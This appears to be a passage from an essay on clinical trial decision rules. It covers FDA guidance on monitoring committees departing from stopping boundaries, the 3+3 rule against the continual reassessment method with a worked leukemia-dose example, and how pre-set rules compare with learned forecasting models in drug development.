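Committees usually recommend stopping when a result crosses the boundary, but the FDA says in the 2006 guidance that they are "not obligated" to do so. They might recommend continuing, for example, if a drug clearly works but new safety concerns make it uncertain whether the benefit is worth the risk. A formula that tests only one outcome doesn't account for this trade-off.

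The committee can continue a trial after a result crosses the boundary for benefit without raising the chance of a false positive, though patients may wait longer for a good drug. But if it stops the trial and claims success before the result reaches the boundary, the chance of a false positive is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%.

CHARM was a program of three trials that tested candesartan in patients with chronic heart failure. Applied Clinical Trials reports that by the fourth interim analysis the program had met its stopping criterion, with 24% fewer deaths on candesartan than on placebo, but the committee let the trials continue. In the final results, the reduction in deaths was 9%.

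Applied Clinical Trials presents the decision to continue as a good one, because stopping would have given doctors an exaggerated estimate of the benefit. But results that cross a high boundary tend to shrink afterward even when a drug works, so the smaller figure doesn't prove that the committee was right. If candesartan really reduced deaths by 9%, some patients who stayed on placebo may have died because the trial continued. One case also can't show whether overriding the statistical rule helps on average.

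The monitoring committee normally makes a recommendation, and the sponsor decides whether to accept it. Some trials give the decision to a steering committee, which may include the trial's investigators. One example is a Dutch trial of surgery and chemotherapy for colorectal cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Its protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, requires the steering committee to tell the ethics committee whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice. The steering committee can still reject good advice, but an outside body will find out.

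The FDA's draft recommends that monitoring committees keep minutes of every meeting and write a report explaining any change they propose. The agency may ask for the records after the trial. If a committee proposes no change, the report can be a single sentence, so the sponsor learns almost nothing about the interim results.

Researchers can also disclose a departure from the planned statistical rule when they publish. *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign* describes a trial with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for three interim analyses and a final one. The final threshold was a p-value of 0.0412, but the researchers state that they did not apply it. Using the ordinary 0.05 instead would raise the overall false positive rate slightly above 5%. Because the researchers reported both the plan and the departure, readers can check whether the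 departure affects the conclusion.

### Two ways to choose a dose

The first trials of a new cancer drug usually look for its maximum tolerated dose. This is the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often 20% to 35%, would have a dose-limiting side effect, one too severe to accept. Too high a dose injures patients, and too low a dose may not treat their cancer.

Most dose-finding trials in cancer use the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting side effect, the next three receive the next dose up. If one has such a side effect, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves to the next dose only if none of those three has one. Once two patients have had a dose-limiting side effect at the same dose, the trial ends, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

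The rule is easy to follow at the bedside, but it uses only results from the current dose and doesn't let doctors set the level of risk they are willing to accept. In 1990, John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed an alternative, the continual reassessment method. Doctors first choose a target risk and guess the risk at each dose. After each group of patients, a statistical model updates all the estimates and recommends the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

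### One update with numbers

Lévy, Zohar and colleagues (2006), in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)*, used the method to test a leukemia drug at five doses with a target risk of 33%. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, explain the model behind the trial. The risk at a given dose is

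1/(1 + e^−(3 + ad)),

where a is the one number that the model learns. Each dose has its own value of d, which the statisticians set so that a = 1 reproduces the doctors' original guess. For the 5 mg dose, d is −3.71, which gives a risk of 33% when a is 1.

Before the trial, the average value of a was 1, with wide uncertainty around it. The first three patients received 0.5 mg, and none had a dose-limiting side effect. The chance of that result would be only 12% if a were 0.5, but 86% if a were 1, so the result makes low values of a less likely. Weighting each possible value by the chance it gives this result raises the average to about 1.70. At 5 mg, the log-odds of a dose-limiting side effect are then 3 − 3.71 × 1.70 = −3.31, so the estimated risk falls from 33% to 3.5%.

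The table shows the estimated risk at every dose. The figures for the first two groups are published, and the rest are calculated from the same model.

| Daily dose per square meter of body surface | Doctors' guess | After the first group | After the second group | End of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 5% | 0.1% | 7% | 6% |
| 1 mg | 10% | 0.3% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 mg | 15% | 0.6% | 19% | 17% |
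| 5 mg | 33% | 3.5% | 39% | 36% |
| 6 mg | 50% | 11% | 55% | 53% |

After the first group, the estimated risk closest to 33% was 11%, at the highest dose of 6 mg. The method therefore recommended going straight to that dose, 12 times the one the patients had just received. Three patients on a tiny dose reveal little about the highest one, but a model with a single adjustable number uses results at one dose to update its risk estimates for all the others.

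The investigators refused on ethical grounds and gave the next three patients 3 mg. One of them developed very high blood sugar and went into a coma. The model then recommended 5 mg. The remaining 12 patients received that dose, and four had dose-limiting side effects. Lévy and colleagues chose 5 mg as the maximum tolerated dose. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the risk of dose-limiting side effects at 5 mg ran from 16% to 59%.

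The investigators' decision probably spared patients some harm. By the final estimates, three patients on 6 mg would have had 1.6 dose-limiting side effects on average, compared with 0.5 on 3 mg. But no patient took 6 mg, so the 1.6 figure comes entirely from the model.

### The limits people set

Trial teams can turn objections like this into rules before the first patient arrives. One common rule forbids skipping an untested dose. Another forbids raising the dose immediately after a patient has had a dose-limiting side effect. A team may also start below its best guess. The Viola trial of a leukemia treatment, for example, began at the third of seven doses although the team expected the fourth to be right. Similar limits appear outside cancer research. The protocol *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* combines the continual reassessment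 method with a ban on skipping doses.

The team can see the method's recommendations before the trial. In a group of three patients, from zero to three can have dose-limiting side effects, so the first two groups can produce only 16 sequences of results. The statistician can list the recommended dose after each sequence, and the doctors can ask for changes if any dose looks dangerous. Wheeler and colleagues also recommend simulating many trials to see how the design behaves when, for example, even the lowest dose is too toxic.

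During the trial, a safety committee may choose a different dose from the one the model recommends. The committee may know about milder side effects, while the model counts only dose-limiting ones. Doctors' fear of losing the power to overrule the model has been one obstacle to using the method.

People can also change the recommendation by changing the data. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, investigators recorded patient 11's severe weakness as a dose-limiting side effect. After patient 26 also had a dose-limiting side effect, the safety committee reclassified patient 11's weakness because it had resolved on the day it occurred. The committee then raised the dose for patient 27. Two later patients had dose-limiting liver reactions at a still higher dose, and the trial settled on the dose patient 27 had received. The reclassification may have been medically sound, but the committee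 made it when it was about to choose the next dose. The researchers reported the change, so readers can question it.

### How often each method finds the right dose

Statisticians can calculate the accuracy of the 3+3 rule exactly for any assumed set of risks. Suppose the doctors in the leukemia trial had guessed the risks correctly, so that 5 mg had a 33% risk. The trial would move past 5 mg if none of the first three patients had a dose-limiting side effect (a 30% chance), or if one did and none of the next three did (a 13% chance). To select 5 mg, the trial would have to pass the first four doses and then stop at 6 mg.

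The rule would select the right dose only 26% of the time. It would select too low a dose 66% of the time and too high a dose 5% of the time. In the remaining 3%, it would reject even the lowest dose. Its mistakes are mostly cautious, which protects the patients in the trial but could leave later patients with a weaker treatment.

Wheeler and colleagues cite many comparisons in which the continual reassessment method was more likely than other designs to find the right dose and treated more patients near it. The method still makes many mistakes in small trials. As an example, they suggest choosing a trial size that lets the method find the right dose 50% of the time.

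*Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* reports simulation results for both methods in a cancer trial. When the true maximum tolerated dose was 100 mg per square meter, the 3+3 rule's average estimate was 86.7 and the continual reassessment method's was 99.2. When the true dose was 150, the averages were 125 and 141, and the continual reassessment method needed about 16 patients instead of 19. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so these figures don't show how often either method was right. The simulation also generated side effects from a logistic curve, which may have helped the continual reassessment method because it often assumes that shape.

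Researchers have nevertheless been slow to adopt model-based designs. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review that found them in 20 of 1,235 phase 1 trials published between 1991 and 2006 (1.6%). A later review found them in 92 of 1,712 trials from 2008 to 2014 (5.4%), and 59 of those used the continual reassessment method. The current share may well be higher, but these better designs went largely unused for decades. Besides the fear of losing control, Wheeler and colleagues blame a lack of expertise and convenient software.

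### A rule, a departure and a record

For both stopping boundaries and dose-finding models, people choose the goal and the acceptable risk, then fix the rule before the data arrive. A committee may depart from the rule for a reason the formula doesn't cover, and it records what it did and why. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the FDA's 2019 guidance on trials that change as data accumulate also accepts that a committee's recommendations may deviate from the planned algorithm.

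If the rule is written in advance, a reviewer can see when a committee departs from it and ask what the committee knew that the rule didn't account for. Reviewers can also count later how often such departures helped, as with any other reversal of a model's recommendation. If a committee decides case by case, nobody can tell whether an unusual decision reflects new evidence or a wish to keep the project going.

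A drug company could use the same design for go/no-go decisions, even with a model that is sometimes wrong. It could set a decision threshold before it receives the model's forecast, list acceptable reasons for departing from that threshold, and have people outside the project team review the evidence first.

### Where the comparison with a learned model fails

Statisticians can calculate the error rate of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary before the trial. If a drug has no effect, the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit or a harm, including about a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. These rates hold if the researchers randomize patients properly, look at the data as planned, and enroll enough patients for the statistical approximation to work. The calculation doesn't depend on how similar drugs did in the past, so it works equally well for familiar and new drug targets.

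The continual reassessment method has no such universal guarantee. Its accuracy depends on the true risks, which nobody knows in advance, and it assumes that risk rises with dose. But the model is simple enough for a statistician to simulate under many possible sets of risks. The team can then see when it fails and add a limit, such as the ban on skipping doses.

A model trained on thousands of past trials provides neither kind of assurance. Its developers can measure its error rate on old projects, but that rate may not hold for a new type of drug or after companies change which projects they advance. They can't list every possible input, as a statistician can list the 16 results from two groups of patients, and they can't simulate biology that nobody yet understands.

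This also makes departures from a learned model harder to judge. A monitoring committee knows that continuing past a boundary for benefit won't increase the chance of a false positive. No comparable theorem covers an executive's decision to overrule a model's forecast or to follow it. The company can estimate the error rates of both choices only from its own results, and the model may change several times before there are enough results to judge it.
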